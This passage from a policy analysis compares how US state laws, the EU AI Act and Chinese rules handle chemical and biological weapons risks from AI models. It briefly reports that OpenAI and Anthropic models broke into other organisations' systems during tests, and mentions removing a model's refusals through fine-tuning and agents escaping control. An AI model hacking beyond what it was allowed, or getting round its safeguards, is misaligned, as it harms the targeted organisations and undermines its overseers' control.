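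**The developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the day of release.** It may leave out details that would help an attacker. But it must not claim that the tests found nothing if they did find something, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

**A company may still release a dangerous model unless its own framework forbids this.** Even then, it could change the framework. The wording of the laws apparently gives it 30 days after the change to publish the new text and its justification, so it might release the model before publishing either. Such a change would attract attention, and employees in California and Illinois could take their concerns to the authorities. But if the company followed the procedure, releasing a dangerous model would not in itself break these laws.

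If someone used the model in an attack that caused harm on the scale set out in the definition, the company would have 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois. An attempt that the company blocked in time, like those Anthropic described in September 2026, would apparently not count as an incident, because the definition requires harm. The first Illinois audit would not begin until 2028.

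### Are the state laws worth having?

Before SB 53, a developer could leave biology out of its system cards, or stop publishing them, without breaking any rule. California's legislators gave this as a reason to act, finding that the major companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law made the voluntary practice mandatory and set a penalty for lying. The change is modest but useful, since the public has few other sources of information about what current models can do.

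Some critics consider the laws too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. The Illinois audits partly address this concern. The fines are also small, as $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one. Some critics also want the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, a power that all three states left out. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed this, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

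The technology industry objects to AI rules that differ from state to state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and the CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The objection is much less persuasive against SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, because a company that meets the shortest deadlines and pays for the Illinois audit has done most of what the other two states require.

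A better argument for a national rule is that a biological attack would not stop at a state border, and most of the expertise needed to assess the risk is federal. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes broad federal override of state laws. Yet at a panel in December 2026, Keith reported, he said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. But Congress has not yet written such a rule, so removing the state laws first would leave developers with no binding duty.

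### Can Washington override them?

Federal law can displace state law (pre-emption), but normally only through a statute or a regulation based on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans tried again in November to pre-empt state AI laws.

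Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore invalid. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists as an open question whether a court will rule on the government's theories.

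Federal pressure on states can work without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill by Fiefia, calling it "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The existing laws in California and New York survived the federal campaign, and Illinois passed its own law during it.

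Congress has meanwhile moved from proposing a simple freeze on state AI laws to discussing what a federal rule should contain. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but it is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws.

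The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has since outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and at the end of November Trahan had not released the full text. Under her version, Illinois could keep its annual audits if Congress required less, but any federal deadline shorter than California's 15 days would probably override it.

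## What does the EU AI Act require on chemical and biological risks?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. The Act has no article on chemical or biological weapons, but a recital and a voluntary code explain that systemic risks include help with such weapons. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market, whereas no American state can block the release of one under its AI law.

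The Act is better known for banning certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and for imposing strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. Neither set of rules mentions weapons. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That is more than double the maximum fine for failing to assess whether a model helps people build weapons.

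The omission matters less than it might seem. The high-risk rules depend on what a company intends its system to do, and no company sells a chatbot for advice on making weapons. A ban on using AI to make a nerve agent would add little to the criminal laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires. The Act also doesn't cover orders for synthetic DNA, which a separate proposal, the European Biotech Act, addresses.

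### Which models the duty covers

*Article 51* sets out two ways in which a general-purpose model can come under the systemic-risk rules. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. There is no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with few customers has the same basic duties as Google.

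The Act uses the term "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or after learning that it will (Recital 112, copy on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman). The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

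The second way is for the Commission to designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the model's autonomy and how many people use it. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, but doesn't mention weapons. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and experts dispute whether specialised biological models qualify.

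The compute threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. A higher threshold would let officials concentrate on fewer companies. But as models become more efficient, one below the new threshold could still be good at biology, so the power to designate individual models would matter more.

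### What the law itself requires

*Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it behave badly;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

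None of this mentions chemistry or biology, but Recital 110 of the Act does. It lists risks identified by "international approaches", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". The Commission gave the same example when it presented the Code in July 2025, according to the security association ASIS International. A provider that tested only for hacking would struggle to argue that it had assessed its model's systemic risks.

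Article 55 does not specify which biological tests a company should run, how much uplift is too much or when the company should hold a model back. The Code of Practice does not settle these questions either, but it provides a procedure for answering them.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and go through the following process at least once before it puts a new model on the market.

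The company first **identifies** the risks, and must always consider CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents. A model can do this by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the harm they could cause, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

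The Code clearly covers help for both novices and experts, while the American state laws leave this uncertain. However, it doesn't define "significantly". It treats the four kinds of weapon as one risk, so a company could concentrate on biology, where most of the research is, and do much less on chemicals.

The next step is **analysis**. The company writes scenarios of how its model could lead to harm, gathers outside information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

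The Code requires testers to be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the attackers in the scenario. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Teams need expertise in the relevant field, normally a doctorate or three years' work in it. The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it has searched and found none or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed.

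However, the Code lets the company choose which kinds of test to run, listing studies of human uplift, question sets and simulations as options. That choice could determine the result, since tests on a computer have shown much more uplift than laboratory work has. A company that used only written questions might overstate the risk, and one that relied on a small trial with novices might miss what the model could do for an expert.

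The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework must divide the CBRN risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are roughly the kind of tiers the Code describes. The company must also explain why using its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin because tests may miss capabilities and attackers may defeat safeguards.

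The Code contains no tiers of its own for CBRN, so each signatory sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. Two signatories could therefore get the same test result and reach opposite decisions. But once a signatory has concluded that a risk is unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the model as it is.

**Mitigation** is the last step. The company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and add safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering answers or giving access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to bypass them. CSET explains that the company must then repeat the whole process until all the identified risks are acceptable.

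### What the regulator learns

By the day it launches a model, a signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company must normally provide an update at least every six months.

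The AI Office therefore receives much more than companies usually publish in a system card. The public may receive less than under California's law, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. A company has 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One death is enough to require a report, which is far less harm than the American state laws count as catastrophic. A foiled attack, which the Code calls a near miss, has no reporting deadline, but the company may have to reassess the model and update its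 report.

The company in the earlier example finds in March 2027 that its unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If it has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in Europe, it must compare the result with its own risk tiers and add safeguards if the risk is too high. It could rewrite the tiers instead, as it could in California, but it would have to explain the change in a log and send the AI Office the new framework within five business days.

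The company still wouldn't need permission to launch. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits a shorter version without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Customers could therefore already be using the model when officials learn the details of tests suggesting it is dangerous.

### How voluntary is the Code?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 still requires companies that do not sign to test their models, reduce the risks and report incidents. They must also show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Companies that sign can point to the Code as evidence that they have complied.

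By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers weapons. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

Refusing to sign the Code may make little difference to what a company must do. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires testing, but the explicit requirement to use outsiders is in the Code. Her comment suggests that the Commission will use the Code as a guide to what the law requires of everyone,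 including Meta.

Leaving developers to set the acceptable level of risk is harder to defend. Three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But European officials would have had the same trouble as American legislators in choosing a limit on uplift, and a number written into the Code in 2025 might already be out of date. The Code's approach is reasonable if officials can recognise a bad justification and are willing to reject it.

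If its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In practice, this puts the EU between the two approaches that American legislators have considered, because companies set the limits, as in SB 53, but a regulator can overrule them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

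Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a single violation.

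The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The second covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

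The Commission's main concern so far has been hacking. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had already told the Commission, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

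On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. Virkkunen admitted that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. By early December the Commission had apparently not opened a formal investigation, fined anyone or restricted a model under Article 55.

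There is no public sign that the Commission has pressed a company specifically on chemical or biological risk. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity, though she warned that future models might help terrorists or be useful for developing biological weapons. The August questions about outside evaluation and monitoring are relevant to weapons. But the CBRN part of the Code is untested, and it is unclear what the Commission would consider an inadequate biological assessment.

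The Commission's own expertise will matter a lot. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that ordinary EU hiring would lose the best candidates to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission now has a scientific panel of 60 experts and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. Until those facilities are running, it will mostly have to judge biological risk from tests that companies ran or paid for.

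### Foreign developers and exclusions

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). A developer that stays out of the European market has no such duties, even if someone uses its model to plan an attack in Europe.

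Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence laboratory could therefore use AI to study nerve agents without following the Act, although the Chemical Weapons Convention would still limit what the laboratory could make. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) lists the military exclusion among the gaps that leave room for future action.

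The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university can build a model to study viruses under this exemption, and that model may be the kind that worries biosecurity experts. The exemption wouldn't cover a company that sells the same model for other purposes.

A third exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's hacking incidents, which happened during tests. The Commission could argue that it does, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development and the Code requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life. The same uncertainty would arise if a researcher at an American company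 used an unreleased model to design a toxin.

People who modify someone else's model also mostly fall outside the provider duties, since they become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals with a little extra training would probably not qualify. The original developer has to anticipate this before release, because the Code requires safeguards that can withstand such tampering. If a developer can't make the safeguards strong enough, it may have to keep the parameters private.

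## What do China's AI rules say about chemical and biological weapons?

China's binding AI rules do not mention chemical or biological weapons. The Chinese texts that do mention them are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. But China, unlike the EU and the American states, requires a company to file a safety assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. If regulators decided to test for dangerous information about these weapons, they could use the assessment to keep models that can provide it off the market.

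| Text | Status | What it says about these weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Interim measures on generative AI, 2023** | Binding | Nothing |
| **Basic safety requirements, February 2024** | Technical document for filing | One sentence telling companies to focus on the risk |
| **AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024** | Guidance | Lists misuse by non-experts and advises keeping weapons data out of training |
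| **Framework 2.0, September 2025** | Guidance | Explains how models and retrieval tools could spread weapons knowledge |
| **National standard GB/T 45654, November 2025** | Recommended, supports filing | Nothing |
| **Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026** | Binding | Nothing in its AI article |

### The filing system

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023 with six other government bodies. They forbid content that, for example, incites people against the state, promotes terrorism or is pornographic. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so an organisation that develops a model for research or for its own use is exempt.

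Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for new chatbots. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service, with a safety assessment, with the CAC's office in its province. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes a regime in which the authorities must assess and approve every AI system, although in theory a filing is less than a licence. The law firm adds that, strictly speaking, this makes services hosted abroad illegal.

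A Chinese company has to satisfy an official before it launches a model, while no American or EU rule requires a developer to get permission first.

The 2017 Cybersecurity Law is the other binding text. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* reports that amendments to it took effect on 1 January 2026, as part of a wider update with a particular focus on AI safety. The law's new AI article commits the state to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives officials a basis for later rules but does not require developers to test their models.

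### What the safety assessment tests

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025; GB/T 45654) is the national standard that supports filing and testing. It has applied since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

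None of the 31 categories is about weapons. The closest are content that endangers national security, the promotion of terrorism or extremism, and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". An official could interpret any of these to include instructions for making a weapon. But accurate advice on growing a pathogen doesn't promote terrorism, and someone writing test questions for that category would naturally think of propaganda. Companies don't have to prepare any test questions on nerve agents, though they must prepare at least 50 on age discrimination.

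The pass mark is also badly suited to weapons. A company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 90% applies to the whole sample, so a model could fail every question in one category and still pass, since a category with 50 of 2,000 questions would make up only 2.5% of the total.

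A second test uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The model must refuse 95% of them. A category with 20 questions makes up 4% of a 500-question bank, so a model that answered all 20 could pass this test too. These margins make sense for offensive content, where an occasional bad answer does limited damage, but a single useful answer about weapons could do serious harm if it reached the wrong person.

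The standard also discourages unnecessary refusals. A model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content. Dangerous biology questions often look like ordinary ones, so a provider that followed this rule literally would answer many dangerous questions. In practice, a provider that refused them anyway would probably not be penalised, because the test for excessive refusals concentrates on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and gender.

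Some of the general requirements could still help. Providers must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and they must reassess a model after an important update. Whether the monitoring would catch someone looking for help with a weapon depends on what the company has set its filters to detect.

The national standard's predecessor was more explicit. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, told providers to focus on risks such as the use of generative AI to "create biological or chemical weapons". The sentence was in the general provisions, which also told companies to assess their services and submit a report when they filed. The later chapters on testing covered the 31 risks. The final national standard doesn't contain the sentence, so a company preparing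 to file in 2026 finds less about weapons in the official requirements than it would have in the spring of 2024.

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard, so not following it isn't an offence in itself, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

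### The same dangerous result in China

Suppose a Chinese company tests its model in March 2027 and finds that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. No Chinese AI rule appears to require the company to run that test, or to tell anyone the result while only its own staff use the model.

A company must file a safety assessment before launching a public chatbot. The assessment has no heading for weapons, though a careful company might report a weapons-related result under national security. If officials learned of that result, they could delay the launch.

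If the company instead published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it would apparently not have to file, because both the interim measures and the national standard cover services. A second company that built a public chatbot on the model would have to file. TC260's 2024 requirements also limited such companies to foundation models that had gone through filing, which gives open-weight developers a commercial reason to file anyway. These filing rules don't affect a person who downloads the model and runs it at home.

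### What the frameworks advise

The passages about weapons are in a separate series of documents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk that AI could help people without expertise to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order has the same four verbs in the same order, so the Chinese drafters had probably read it.

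Framework 1.0 recommends two main countermeasures. Developers should select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data about these weapons, and they should get better at tracing how customers use their systems, to prevent anyone from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. The official English text uses "should" for the first measure, although DLA Piper's summary says such data "must not be used" in training. Neither wording would be legally binding in a document of this kind.

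The framework also proposed registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. This resembles the compute thresholds in American and European law, but the framework gave no figure.

A year later, Framework 2.0 explained the danger in more detail. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the passage. Developers train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Without effective controls, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn about the weapons and even make and use them.

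Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. If training can't avoid that knowledge, the main countermeasure is too weak. Framework 2.0 again advises developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which can remove a weapons manual but not the chemistry and biology that a useful model has to know. Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a system from retrieving weapons documents after training.

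There is even less advice on open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the risk that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposes strengthening assessments of how security flaws pass from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Framework 1.0 recommends tracing a customer's end use, but this isn't possible once the customer has downloaded the model.

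Framework 2.0 also introduced a system for grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the three factors that together determine the level: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Scale is a poor guide to weapons risk, since a biological model with a few hundred users could be more dangerous than a popular shopping assistant. Sheehan and Singer consider the system high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. Regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it.

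### Who wrote them, and with what authority

The frameworks have no legal force, but the people who wrote them are close to those who make binding rules. According to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, and AI institutions, research institutes and companies took part. The announcement calls the result a technical document of TC260. Its acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to follow any rules based on the framework.

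Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the United States, which is also voluntary. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued it at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The framework's preface concentrates on AI agents, automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves, and describes the aim as a stronger consensus on how to manage AI risks in practice. The Foreign Ministry described the framework's contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), so the new version does not appear to have changed the series'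 legal status.

### How guidance can become binding

Chinese guidance can gain legal force in several ways. Officials can write it into a recommended standard and use that standard to judge filings, as they do with GB/T 45654. They can also issue a mandatory national standard, which companies must follow whether or not they have to file, or the government can include the guidance in a regulation or law. SESEC expected Chinese standards to follow the basic elements of Framework 1.0 within months, and thought later AI legislation would probably draw on it.

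This has happened with the labelling of AI-generated content, and it took about a year. Framework 1.0 called for labelling standards in September 2024. Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and that some of the labelling standards were in effect by October. TC260 has started the same process for risk grading. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on it.

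More than two years after Framework 1.0, there is still no sign of a standard or filing requirement that tests for weapons knowledge. The one sentence on weapons that was linked to filing is gone, while the guidance now discusses weapons at greater length.

In 2026, Chinese regulators worked mostly on risks other than chemical and biological weapons. In July the authorities began work on a state-led safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns behind it. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

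China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, The Standard reports. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would have more force than GB/T 45654, but one on agents escaping control wouldn't necessarily cover a chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions.

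China may also pass broader legislation. Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

The CAC and TC260 could add weapons to the national standard as a 32nd risk, with its own questions and a separate pass mark, without waiting for a new law. The assessment would still mainly show whether a model produces forbidden content. To measure how much the model helps someone make a weapon, they would need uplift tests like those the EU's Code lists, and people qualified to judge the results.

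### What developers and institutes do

Some Chinese organisations already go further than the rules require. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Zhipu AI, a large developer now called Z.AI, joined the safety pledges companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to hold back a model if they can't keep the risk below them. The Chinese government did not join the statement that other governments issued at the summit.

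The most developed Chinese approach is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework is voluntary, separate from the TC260 series, and covers biological and chemical threats. Its yellow-line thresholds give early warning of a risk, and its red-line thresholds mark risks that developers should not accept.

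The laboratory also tested leading models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line in any area tested. For biology and chemistry, however, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work. The tests were run only on computers, but they assess what a model can do for an attacker, as Anthropic's thresholds do and the national standard does not. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped to draft TC260's 2024 requirements, so the committee could turn to an existing contributor for this expertise.

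Academics with links to foreign policy have also taken up the subject. In February 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy discussed AI misuse by non-state actors with two foreign organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The report that followed in March, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), covers this misuse and its effect on international security. One chapter is about terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another is about whether China and the United States could contain the risk.

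### Serious concern or diplomatic signal?

A sceptic could read the frameworks as diplomacy. The first two versions came with official English translations, and Framework 2.0 links its predecessor to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese foreign policy programme. On this reading, China looks responsible by listing the same dangers as Western texts, partly in the same words, while placing little burden on its companies.

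Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The CAC released it at its own cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly, a week later, would have been a better place to reach a foreign audience. Framework 1.0 had also already led to Chinese standards. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version's discussion of extreme risks, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, was among the most important changes.

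Sheehan and Singer are probably right that Framework 2.0 is meant for a domestic audience, but it could still have little effect on weapons. It covers nearly 30 risks, and control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence partly through the annual frameworks. Sheehan and Singer also think that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, and that its system for evaluating the most advanced models lags behind the American one.

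The history of the 2024 requirements is the best evidence for the sceptics, because TC260 included a sentence on weapons in a document linked to filing and then removed it. The drafters may have thought the sentence too vague to test, or considered the framework a better place for it. Chinese experts seem to regard the danger as real, but regulators have not yet considered it urgent enough to make companies test for it.

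## Why do specialised biology and chemistry models fall outside most AI rules?

Most AI rules define the models they cover by how much computation went into training them and how wide a range of tasks they can do. These criteria work well for identifying new leading chatbots. But a model that designs proteins or drug molecules can be among the best in the world at that task with a hundredth of a leading chatbot's training compute, and it may be unable to do anything else. No AI rule in force in the United States, the European Union or China clearly requires the developer of such a model to check whether it could help someone make a weapon.

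ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is a good test case because its developers published figures about it. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's description, such as a stretch of the chain, a piece of the shape or keywords about function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used it to design a new fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its nearest known relative (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2024).

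ESM3 comes in three sizes. The largest has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07×10^24 operations to train. Biohub's original release post, *ESM3*, claims that this was probably the most compute ever applied to a biological model. Users can reach the two larger versions only through the company's servers, which apply safety filters to requests. Researchers can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, and run it themselves. Hayes and colleagues report that models of that size took at most 2.7×10^21 operations to train, about 400 times fewer than the largest.

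### Do protein sequences count as language?

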